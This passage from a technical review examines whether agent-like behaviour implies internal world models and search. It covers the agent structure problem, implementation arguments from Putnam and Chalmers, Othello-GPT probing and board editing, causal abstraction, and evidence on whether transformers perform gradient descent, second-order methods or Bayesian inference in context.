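| Theorem | Strongest claim it guarantees | A system that satisfies it without search |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Behavior fits a model | A regulator that always seals the room |
| Richens and colleagues | Transition probabilities are recoverable | A table of the best action for every goal and history |
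| Nayebi | Memory encodes some distinctions and, coarsely, uses them | A full log of observations with a table of bets |
| Virgo and colleagues | Behavior fits a model that the observer chooses | A doorstop |

No other proof from the same assumptions could change the last column. A theorem whose premises concern only the policy applies equally to any two systems with the same policy, and a lookup table can have the same policy as a planner. To prove that a system searches, a theorem needs a premise that a lookup table fails to satisfy. A limit on size is the obvious candidate, but as with Harwood's bound, a program too short to be a pure lookup table may still contain nothing anyone would call search.

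### The agent structure problem

Garrabrant's conjecture began in 2019 as the question of whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. He used "agent-like architecture" to mean, roughly, a world model, a goal and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He did not consider the question precise. Part of the problem is to find definitions that make the answer "yes" without making it trivial. The answer would be trivial if "agent-like behavior" meant behavior that only such an architecture can produce.

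Garrabrant doesn't accept a giant lookup table as a counterexample, because the only way to find a table that behaves like an agent may be to use an agent. A program that prints every possible table is no counterexample either, since someone would have to pick out the right one. In the longer version of his conjecture, he therefore says that there must be agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history or in whatever process brought it to our attention. He also wants the definition broad enough to include evolution, which would then be the agent behind a wasp's fixed routines.

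This version is more plausible but much less useful to someone studying a particular system. If the agent may be anywhere in the system's past, we can't tell from agent-like behavior whether the system itself can make new plans. Every trained network has an optimization process in its past, because training is one.

Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, wants the structure to be in the system itself. He starts from Thomas Kwa's $5,000 offer for a proof that if a system steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states, it very likely has an internal world model and a search process. The probability should approach 1 as systems get larger or optimize more strongly. Wentworth later added that the system must do this *robustly*, after Thane Ruthenis noticed that the condition was missing. Ruthenis's example was a thermostat that could keep a room warm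 even if a hostile human civilization were trying to cool it.

Wentworth uses "search" to mean a part of the system that takes in any of a wide range of problems, returns a solution, and doesn't otherwise interact with the rest of the system. It need not list actions and evaluate each one, so this is broader than explicit search as defined at the start, but it is still a claim about structure. The world model must likewise be a distinct part that takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. A proof of behavioral equivalence "gets no credit", and neither does a theorem about environments without hidden states. The result of Richens and colleagues, which came out three years later, therefore meets neither requirement. Nayebi's theorem allows hidden states but doesn't establish that the system has separate parts.

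In the comments, Alex Flint described a planner that never stores a world model. It starts with a plan and repeats three steps: draw several world models at random, check how well each fits the evidence, and adjust the plan slightly toward what would work best under each, with larger adjustments for models that fit better. Suppose the planner must choose where along a road an ambulance should wait, and the evidence favors a model with the patient at kilometer 0 over one with the patient at kilometer 8 by three to one. The adjustments balance at kilometer 2, where the ambulance would wait if the planner were minimizing the expected squared distance to the patient, even though the program never stores the three-to-one odds in memory.

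Flint's planner is a good counterexample to the claim that competent planning needs a stored set of beliefs. It is a weaker counterexample to the claim that planning involves models at all, since the program consults one at every step. Flint concedes that his planner would need more computation than one with separate parts, and suggests that it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate them. Limiting the conjecture to efficient planners seems a promising way to make it true, because training usually takes place under limits on computation.

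Flint also listed things that steer distant parts of the world without planning, including a nuclear bomb, a virus that makes a whole population cough, and a computer running a prewritten program that takes over other computers. Adam Jermyn replied that a bomb does the same thing whatever its surroundings, and that the takeover program works only until someone fixes the flaw it exploits, while a planner could look for another. A fourth example, a species that spreads and transforms its surroundings through natural selection, was harder to dismiss. Jermyn thought natural selection has something like a world model in the organisms' DNA and something like very short-sighted planning, but suspected these might not be the right concepts.

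These replies depend mostly on the robustness condition. The condition is reasonable, but the more kinds of interference a system must overcome, the closer the premise comes to saying that the system can solve new problems in general, which is nearly what Wentworth means by search. Wentworth said that a counterexample might lead him to conclude that the problem statement had left something out. He thinks a disproof has to meet a higher standard than a proof, because a proof needs only one realistic way of making the terms precise, while a disproof has to rule out all of them. That standard is fair for a research program, but it makes the conjecture hard to refute.

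Altair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tried to write down the form a theorem would take. They imagine running every policy in a class through varied environments and discarding those that perform badly. The environments have to vary because otherwise a simple trick can succeed. In mazes without loops, for example, a program can reach the exit by always following the left-hand wall. They then discard policies with long descriptions, which removes the lookup tables. The length limit has to be loose enough to keep the ideal agent.

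Altair and colleagues would like a formula that takes a network's size, how long it ran and how well it did, and returns the least amount of agent structure it must have. As the run gets longer and the performance approaches the ideal, that amount should approach its maximum. They say this is not yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined "amount of agent structure". They allow that some policies might perform perfectly with none, and say that a proof of this would be just as exciting.

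Later work has mostly made progress on the information that success requires. One tool is a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved in 2000. Suppose a dial is equally likely to be in any of four positions, which is 2 bits of entropy, and a controller can turn it by any number of positions. If the controller acts blindly, all four positions remain equally likely. If it knows one bit about where the dial is, it can reduce the entropy by at most one bit. In general, observing a system lets a controller reduce the system's entropy by more than it could blindly, but the extra reduction is at most the information the controller has about the system. The theorem doesn't specify what form this information takes, so it isn't a sound basis for a claim about world models. The information is only a statistical dependence between the controller and the system, and the room regulator that heats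 in cold weather and cools in hot weather has that too.

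## How to test whether a model is inside a system

We can test whether a system contains a model by examining its internal states, but we have to decide which of those states count as the model. We can have as much freedom in that decision as in choosing a utility function to fit some behavior. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that with enough freedom we can describe almost any physical object as running any program.

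### Can a rock run a program?

Putnam's 1988 argument concerns ordinary objects such as rocks, which are never in exactly the same physical state twice. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. We watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and label its condition in each minute s₁ to s₇. If A means "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B means "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the program does. Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that, under the right interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar.

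Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that this mapping covers only one run. A program also determines what would happen in other circumstances. If a program has a rule that state C leads to state D, any system running the program would go to D if put into C, even if the system never actually enters C. If someone had warmed Putnam's rock at 12:03, the rock would have gone through different physical states, and nothing guarantees that those would have matched the program.

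Chalmers then showed that this requirement is still too weak. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a memory to the first machine that records every input, we can work out which state the prime tester would be in for each possible record, and label the record with that state. Chalmers also adds a dial, whose positions stand for any states the prime tester can't reach from its starting point. The labels will change correctly for every sequence of inputs, so the first machine counts as running the prime test, even though it never checks whether a number is prime and we did the checking ourselves when we wrote the labels.

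His solution was to divide the program's state into components and require each one to correspond to a separate physical part. If we set one part to its state from one run and the other parts to their states from another, the machine must still continue as the program would. A record of inputs copied into every part fails this test. A fake could pass if every part also recorded the state of all the others, but a fake with three parts would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps.

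Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the weaker claim that over a limited period every open system goes through the same series of states as a program on a particular run. Chalmers could accept this. The claim doesn't help us predict a system, because matching one run doesn't limit what the system does on the next.

### Reading a board from a network

Researchers can apply Chalmers's conditions to neural networks, because they can set any internal value and let the network continue from there. The standard test case is Othello-GPT, which Yetman used as an example against the lookup-table view. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it to predict legal moves from a list of the moves so far. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and never received the rules or a picture of the board.

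To test whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activities, misclassified at least 20% of squares in each of the network's layers. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer, misclassified only 1.7% in the network's best layer.

The extra layer, though, could let the probe work out the board by itself. The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could read the moves from the network's activity and compute the board from them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect this, using probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. Its *control task* gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might always count as an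 adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorized them.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference (*selectivity*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe's score on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. But selectivity is only a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real tags depend on context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb, while a word's control tag never changes. The two tasks may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to what the network encodes.

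Li and colleagues used a different control, an Othello network with random weights. Nonlinear probes on that network misclassified about 25% of the board's squares. The probes' own computation therefore can't fully explain their accuracy on the trained network, and training must have added most of the information they found there.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that linear probes work if they classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view. The best were right 99.6% of the time. The first linear probes had failed because the researchers labeled squares by color. To convert "mine" into a color, a probe would have to reverse its answer on every other move, which a linear probe can't do.

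### Editing the board

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses its record of the board. They adjusted the network's activity until their probe decoded a board with one altered square, for example with a black disc instead of a white one. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones.

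They repeated the test with boards that no legal game can produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more impressive because the network could not have memorized responses to positions that never came up in training. Nanda and colleagues needed only a simpler edit, adding a fixed pattern of activity that stood for "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they erased a disc this way, the errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

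This is strong evidence that the network uses its record of the board, the fourth of the five claims at the start. It may not always need the record, because Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the record still changed the predictions in the second half of the game, so they suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves. The record covers only the present position, and predicting random legal moves doesn't require planning.

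### Testing a whole algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a way to test a hypothesis about an entire calculation. The hypothesis consists of an algorithm and a map from each of its intermediate values to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing an intermediate value always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

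The usual test, an *interchange intervention*, applies patching to both the algorithm and the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls the input for the patched run the base, and the input that supplies the new values the source. An example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose we think that it first adds x and y, holds the sum in a group of neurons L, and then adds z. We can test this as follows:

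1. Run the network on the source (4, 6, 9) and record the activity of L.
2. Run it on the base (1, 2, 3), but overwrite L with the recorded activity.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. For the source, x + y is 10, so the output becomes 10 + 3 = 13.
4. Check whether the network also outputs 13.

Other hypotheses about L predict different outputs:

| What L contributes to the sum | Output after the swap |
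|---|---|
| x + y | 13 |
| x alone | 9 |
| y + z | 16 |
| x + z | 15 |
| x + y + z | 19 |
| Nothing | 6 |

One match could be a coincidence, so we repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The proportion of matches is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Even with a perfect score, L might hold x and y separately rather than their sum, since swapping both numbers has the same effect as swapping their sum. To find out, we would have to swap smaller parts of L. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares hypotheses of this kind, layer by layer, in a version of the language model GPT-2 trained to add three numbers.

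A network may also spread one value over several neurons, for example as the difference between two neurons' activities. The method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore learns the map, adjusting it until swaps in the network produce the outputs the algorithm requires. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies this approach to the language model Llama and concludes that the model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months.

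*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, we may not know where the network represents each value. A stricter version of causal abstraction assigns each value its own part of the network, with no overlap, much as Chalmers required.

### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether such tests lead to a single explanation. They trained a tiny network (two hidden layers of three neurons each) to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program could compute XOR as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

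The network was small enough for them to check every *circuit*, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections that runs from the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, a circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching the network for matches. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

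As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

Chalmers expected physical systems to implement several computations at once, as when one program runs another, and such descriptions can all be true. The explanations that Méloux and colleagues found conflict more directly, because they are at the same level of detail but give different steps. That conflict matters if the question is which algorithm the network contains, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, so few swaps could rule an explanation out. The problem might be less severe in a network with a richer task.

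Studies of language models have given mixed answers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that different inputs for the same task led to different but functionally interchangeable circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Both results could be right, because the first study varied the inputs and the second varied the method. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

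### When any algorithm fits any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a result closer to Putnam's. If the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The proof covers only swapping in values from runs on other inputs. The key assumption is that different inputs always produce different activity in each layer. That activity is then a complete record of the input, like the memory in Chalmers's example, so the map can label each record with whatever state the algorithm would be in. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs form a countable list, that for each output, every layer has some pattern of activity that can lead to it, and that the network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps.

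The experiments by Sutter and colleagues went further than the theorem, because they included networks that couldn't perform the task. In one experiment, the task was to complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the correct name, "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver was named first or second. They used flexible maps to align this algorithm perfectly with language models whose weights were random.

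The maps worked on new sentences but failed when the sentences contained names absent from the maps' training data. Testing a map on unfamiliar inputs is therefore a useful safeguard. Another is to allow only linear maps, whose accuracy followed the network's performance more closely as the network trained. But a linear map may miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, which is also the problem with powerful probes.

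Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some of them link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the value the researchers were looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding an imitation doesn't show that the real feature is missing, because the network might still contain it in a nonlinear form.

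Othello-GPT is less vulnerable to this criticism, even though the first successful probes were nonlinear. Li and colleagues trained their probes to predict the board state and only afterward tested how editing the model's representation of the board affected its moves, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to produce the same kind of output that they later counted as a success, though they tested them on different examples.

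### Using the model for something new

The board in Othello-GPT helps with the task the network was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks also draw on a world model when they learn new tasks. In Othello, for example, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few labeled games, and examined its guesses for other games. If the network generalizes from the board, two games that reach the same board should get the same label, and different boards should often get different labels over many tasks. They call this test an *inductive bias probe*, although it examines only behavior.

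They also trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, even in new solar systems. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to find formulas that fit its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

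The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. A network that receives only the orbit can't calculate the force on an unfamiliar planet, however much physics it has learned. But it could still work out how the force varies with distance, and three of the five formulas don't include distance.

Othello networks also did poorly on the test. They tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reproduce the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

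This is compatible with the linear probes' 99.6% accuracy, because a network can represent the board accurately, use that representation to find legal moves, and still learn new tasks from the list of legal moves rather than from the board. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a network has no model of the board. The test is still useful because the networks that did better on it were also better at learning tasks that depend on the whole board, such as judging which color has more discs.

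## Whether transformers run gradient descent or Bayesian inference in context

Vafa and colleagues taught their networks new tasks by training them further. Language models can also pick up a task from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, which is called *in-context learning*. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat" and ends with "chien". A model that has picked up the task will continue with "dog". Only the network's hidden states change as it processes the prompt (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

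Many researchers think the network runs a learning algorithm as it reads the examples. The two main candidates are gradient descent, which is how people train most neural networks, and Bayesian inference. But a network could match either algorithm's predictions without carrying out its steps.

### Fitting a line in context

It is hard to tell what a language model learns from a prompt about French, because its training data already contained plenty of it. Garg and colleagues therefore trained transformers on prompts made only of numbers. Each prompt lists inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each followed by its output w·x, and ends with a new input x_q, the *query*. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.) The coefficients w change from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer them from the examples.

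The main network had 9.5 million parameters and trained on prompts with 32 million different sets of 20 coefficients. The standard method for this problem, *least squares*, finds the coefficients with the smallest total squared error and needs only 20 examples to recover 20 coefficients exactly. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of about 1.

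Memorization can't explain this. If the network had stored all 32 million sets of coefficients and used the best one for each new prompt, its error would have been about 0.2. Training with only 10,000 sets worked about as well, even though using the best of those would have given an error of about 0.5.

Garg and colleagues conclude that the network encodes a learning algorithm. That is plausible, but several algorithms give the least-squares answer or something close to it, and we can't tell from its low error which of them, if any, the network carries out.

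### One gradient step as an attention layer

Gradient descent starts from a guess at the coefficients, calculates which way the error slopes and moves the coefficients a small distance downhill. For N examples, let the error be

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step from w = 0 with learning rate η gives w₁ = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the query is then

w₁·x_q = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q).

An *attention layer* is the part of a transformer that lets one position in the input draw on others. It gives each of the other positions a score and adds up their *values*, weighted by the scores. Ordinary attention layers first pass the scores through softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. A *linear* attention layer skips this step. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed how to choose a linear layer's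 weights so that each example's score is xᵢ·x_q, its value is yᵢ, and the layer multiplies the total by η/N. The layer then computes exactly the formula above.

For example, take the two examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a learning rate of 0.2 and a query of 3.

- *Gradient descent.* At w = 0 the error has a slope of −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2)/2 = −5. The step changes w to 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3.
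- *Attention.* The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The weighted sum of the values is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplying by 0.2/2 gives 3.

The right answer is 6, so one step isn't enough. More layers can take more steps if each layer also changes the examples' outputs. The first layer subtracts from each output what the new coefficient predicts, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5 to the prediction, raising it from 3 to 4.5. A second step of ordinary gradient descent changes w to 1.5, which also gives a prediction of 4.5.

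The coefficient 1 never appears in the attention calculation. Von Oswald and colleagues mention that one could equally call a single layer of this kind *kernel smoothing*, which predicts by weighting the known outputs according to how similar their inputs are to the query, but they think gradient descent is the better description once there are several layers. That seems right, because the leftover outputs 1 and 2 are then quantities inside the network that we could find and change. If we set both to 0 after the first layer, the prediction should stay at 3, and if we double them, it should rise to 6.

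### From possible weights to trained networks

The construction proves that some weights make a transformer take gradient steps. The claim that small transformers trained on regression prompts learn such weights is stronger, and the claim that language models learn them is much stronger. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that researchers had used evidence for the weaker claims to support the strongest. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also notes that a transformer needs particular weights to run such an algorithm, and that it was unclear whether training could find them.

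For a single linear attention layer, it can. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on prompts with ten examples, then compared it with one gradient step on 10,000 new tasks. The predictions were nearly identical. To compare the algorithms as well, they ran three more tests:

1. They compared the weights. After a simple correction for scale, the trained weights looked like the constructed ones, and a layer whose weights were the average of the two sets performed just as well.
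2. They used inputs from a wider range than in training. The layer's error grew in the same way as the error of gradient descent.
3. They applied the trained layer over and over, though they had trained it to be used once. With each update reduced to 75% of its size, the layer and gradient descent both kept lowering the error for 50 steps.

This is good evidence for a structural claim, because it covers both the layer's weights and its behavior in a role it never had in training. Theory also explains why training should produce such a layer. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single linear attention layer with the best possible weights for linear-regression data takes exactly one gradient step. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved a similar result for *preconditioned* gradient descent, which rescales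 the step differently in different directions. These selection theorems reach a conclusion about structure, but they start from the strong premise that the model is a linear attention layer, which excludes a lookup table as a counterexample.

The match is looser in more realistic networks. Networks with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match their performance with a variant of gradient descent that also corrects for the curvature of the error. In a five-layer network, however, averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked. A single layer with softmax could not perform as well as a gradient step, and adding a second attention head (a parallel copy of the attention calculation) only partly closed the gap. Von Oswald and colleagues described their trained networks as mesa-optimizers, but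 they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

### What deeper networks compute

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied ordinary transformers with softmax. They compared the networks' predictions with several textbook methods, including *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large coefficients. With one coefficient, ridge regression gives

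w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ).

One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

Such comparisons need prompts on which the methods disagree. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), ridge regression with λ = 5 gives w = 10/(5 + 5) = 1, so it predicts 3, as the gradient step does. If we change the second example to (3, 6), the gradient step predicts 6 and ridge regression predicts 4.

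Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes on the network's internal activity. The probes could recover the sum Σ xᵢyᵢ at around the seventh layer and the least-squares coefficients at around the twelfth. In our example, the sum would be 10 and the coefficient 2. As a control, they trained a network on prompts that all had the same coefficients, so that it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes were significantly worse at recovering the sums from this control network.

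They call these results preliminary. The network encoded both quantities nonlinearly, unlike their own constructions. Finding Σ xᵢyᵢ also does little to identify the algorithm, because gradient descent from zero, ridge regression and least squares all use it. The probes show only that the network encodes these quantities, not that it uses them.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) looks instead at how fast the predictions improve from layer to layer. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer, then fitted a new output stage to each layer to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. They compared these predictions with successive steps of gradient descent and *iterative Newton's method*.

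Newton's method solves the least-squares problem by improving an estimate m of 1/Σ xᵢ². In our example Σ xᵢ² is 5, so the right value is 0.2. At each step the method replaces m with 2m − 5m², and the coefficient is 10m. If we start from m = 0.1, the first prediction for the query is 3, the same as after one gradient step, but the later ones soon pull ahead:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
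| Gradient descent | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| Newton's method | 3 | 4.5 | 5.63 | 5.98 |

Each gradient descent step halves the remaining error, while each Newton step squares the error measured as a fraction of the right answer. Gradient descent takes eight steps to reach 5.98.

Each of the transformer's middle layers improved the prediction by about as much as three Newton steps. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with the layer's depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Fu and colleagues then used inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others, which makes gradient descent much slower. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton steps, whereas gradient descent needed 2,000 steps.

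This rules out the simple account in which each layer takes one ordinary gradient step. It doesn't establish that the network runs Newton's method, because another method, BFGS, fit in much the same way. Fu and colleagues therefore conclude only that transformers use some *second-order* method, meaning one that uses the error's curvature as well as its slope. They also mention a later finding by other researchers that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method. The curvature correction that von Oswald and colleagues added has a similar purpose, so the two groups may disagree less than their titles suggest.

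Recent papers have added more candidate algorithms. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) proposes mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent, for a different kind of task. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that deep transformers adapt their calculation from layer to layer, and that depth allows a much richer class of algorithms than preconditioned gradient descent. These proposals may well be right about the networks they describe, but if we can choose a new optimizer for each network, the claim that transformers learn by optimization becomes hard to refute, much like a Bayesian explanation whose prior we can adjust afterward.

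### Changing the prompts

Testing networks on prompts unlike those in training can help narrow down the candidates. Garg and colleagues found their network fairly robust. For example, its error did not increase much when they doubled the size of the query. But *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes another study, which found that when the distribution of prompts shifted, transformers trained on least-squares problems failed in ways that reflected the training distribution. *The Illusion of Replacement* treats this as evidence that those networks had memorized features of their training data and weren't carrying out least squares.

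The failures are evidence against least squares, which works for inputs of any size. They are weaker evidence against gradient descent, because a fixed number of steps with a fixed learning rate also works only for inputs of about the right size. If we triple every number in our example, the pairs become (3, 6) and (6, 12) and the query becomes 9. Least squares correctly predicts 18, while one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 predicts 81. Von Oswald and colleagues observed the same thing in their single layer, and its failures outside its training range were part of the evidence that it takes a gradient step.

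Another approach uses prompts designed to make a method fail. If a transformer ran exactly the same algorithm as a textbook method, a prompt that made one fail should make the other fail too. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which such prompts transferred poorly between transformers and classical algorithms. They also transferred poorly between transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, so networks with the same training may not all learn the same calculation.

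### Gradient descent in language models

The networks discussed so far trained on regression prompts and only had to learn from examples, whereas language models train on ordinary text. In 2023 Dai and colleagues claimed that in-context learning in language models is a hidden form of fine-tuning, as if the examples in the prompt had changed the model's own weights by gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues instead claimed that gradient descent changes the coefficients of a small linear model that exists only while the network processes the prompt.

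Shen and colleagues object to both. Their most general argument is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, while standard gradient descent does not, because it adds up the contributions of all the examples before each step. When they gave LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, the same eight examples in ten different orders, its predictions changed. Some variants of gradient descent process examples one at a time and so also depend on order, but LLaMA's in-context learning was significantly more sensitive to order than the variants they tried.

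This shows that in-context learning in LLaMA isn't equivalent to standard gradient descent. The model could still do something close to it, such as a gradient step that gives later examples more weight. The same argument rules out equivalence to any other method that ignores order, including least squares and some forms of Bayesian inference.

Shen and colleagues also object that the constructed weights look nothing like real ones. In a model of LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the constructed matrices would have to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This argument is weaker because, as von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out, only certain products of the matrices matter, and matrices with hardly any zeros can have the same products.

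Finally, they compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning on the same examples, for tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. The model's ten most likely continuations overlapped less between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between in-context runs with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples also worked poorly, classifying 42% of news stories correctly, compared with 69% for fine-tuning on 512 examples. They also tried fine-tuning only small parts of the model but could not test every part, and they describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

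Dai and colleagues measured whether examples in the prompt change the outputs of a model's attention layers in the same direction as fine-tuning does. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) found that the calculation rescaled the outputs in a way that could give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25.

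They corrected this and added a missing control, an untrained model. An untrained model can't learn from examples, so a similarity it shares with trained models can't explain in-context learning. The trained model scored 0.17 and the untrained one 0.18 on film reviews, and they scored 0.05 and 0.09 on another set of reviews. A second measure, based on attention scores instead of outputs, gave the hypothesis somewhat more support, since the trained model scored higher on three of five datasets.

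The order of computation also gives a reason to expect a mismatch. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. In fine-tuning, the change to each layer also depends on later layers, because the error is measured at the end. Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent with the same restriction as prompt reading, and it raised the average score on the first measure from 0.10 to 0.17. They accept that a looser correspondence may exist but consider the evidence for Dai and colleagues' version very thin. The controls seem to discredit that evidence, but not every form of the idea.

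### Predicting as a Bayesian would

A Bayesian starts with a prior over possible explanations θ, updates it on the data and averages the predictions of all the explanations, weighted by how probable each now is. The result is the *posterior predictive*:

p(next | data) = Σ p(next | θ) · p(θ | data).

Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and we initially consider the two equally likely. After two heads, the probability that it is the 70% coin is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. The probability of heads on the next toss is therefore 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.64.

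Xie and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They assumed that each document in the training data has a hidden *concept* that governs its text. To predict the next word well, a model has to take account of which concept the document probably has. A prompt with several French words and their translations looks like part of a document whose concept is translation, so the best continuation is another translation. They modeled the training data as a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which text depends on hidden states that follow one another with fixed probabilities, and showed that in-context learning occurs under this assumption.

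The argument explains why training a model only to predict text might produce one that learns from examples, but it does so by describing what good predictions would be. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists two questions this account leaves open: how a model obtains the concepts from its training data, and how it uses the examples in a prompt to identify the right one.

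Müller and colleagues used the same logic to build Bayesian predictors deliberately. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), they trained networks on data sampled from a chosen prior until the networks learned the posterior predictive. With our coins, we would generate many sequences of tosses, half from each coin, and train a network to predict the next toss. Of the sequences that begin with two heads, 64% continue with a third, so the network's error is lowest if it outputs 0.64. It can learn to output 0.64 without calculating the 0.84.

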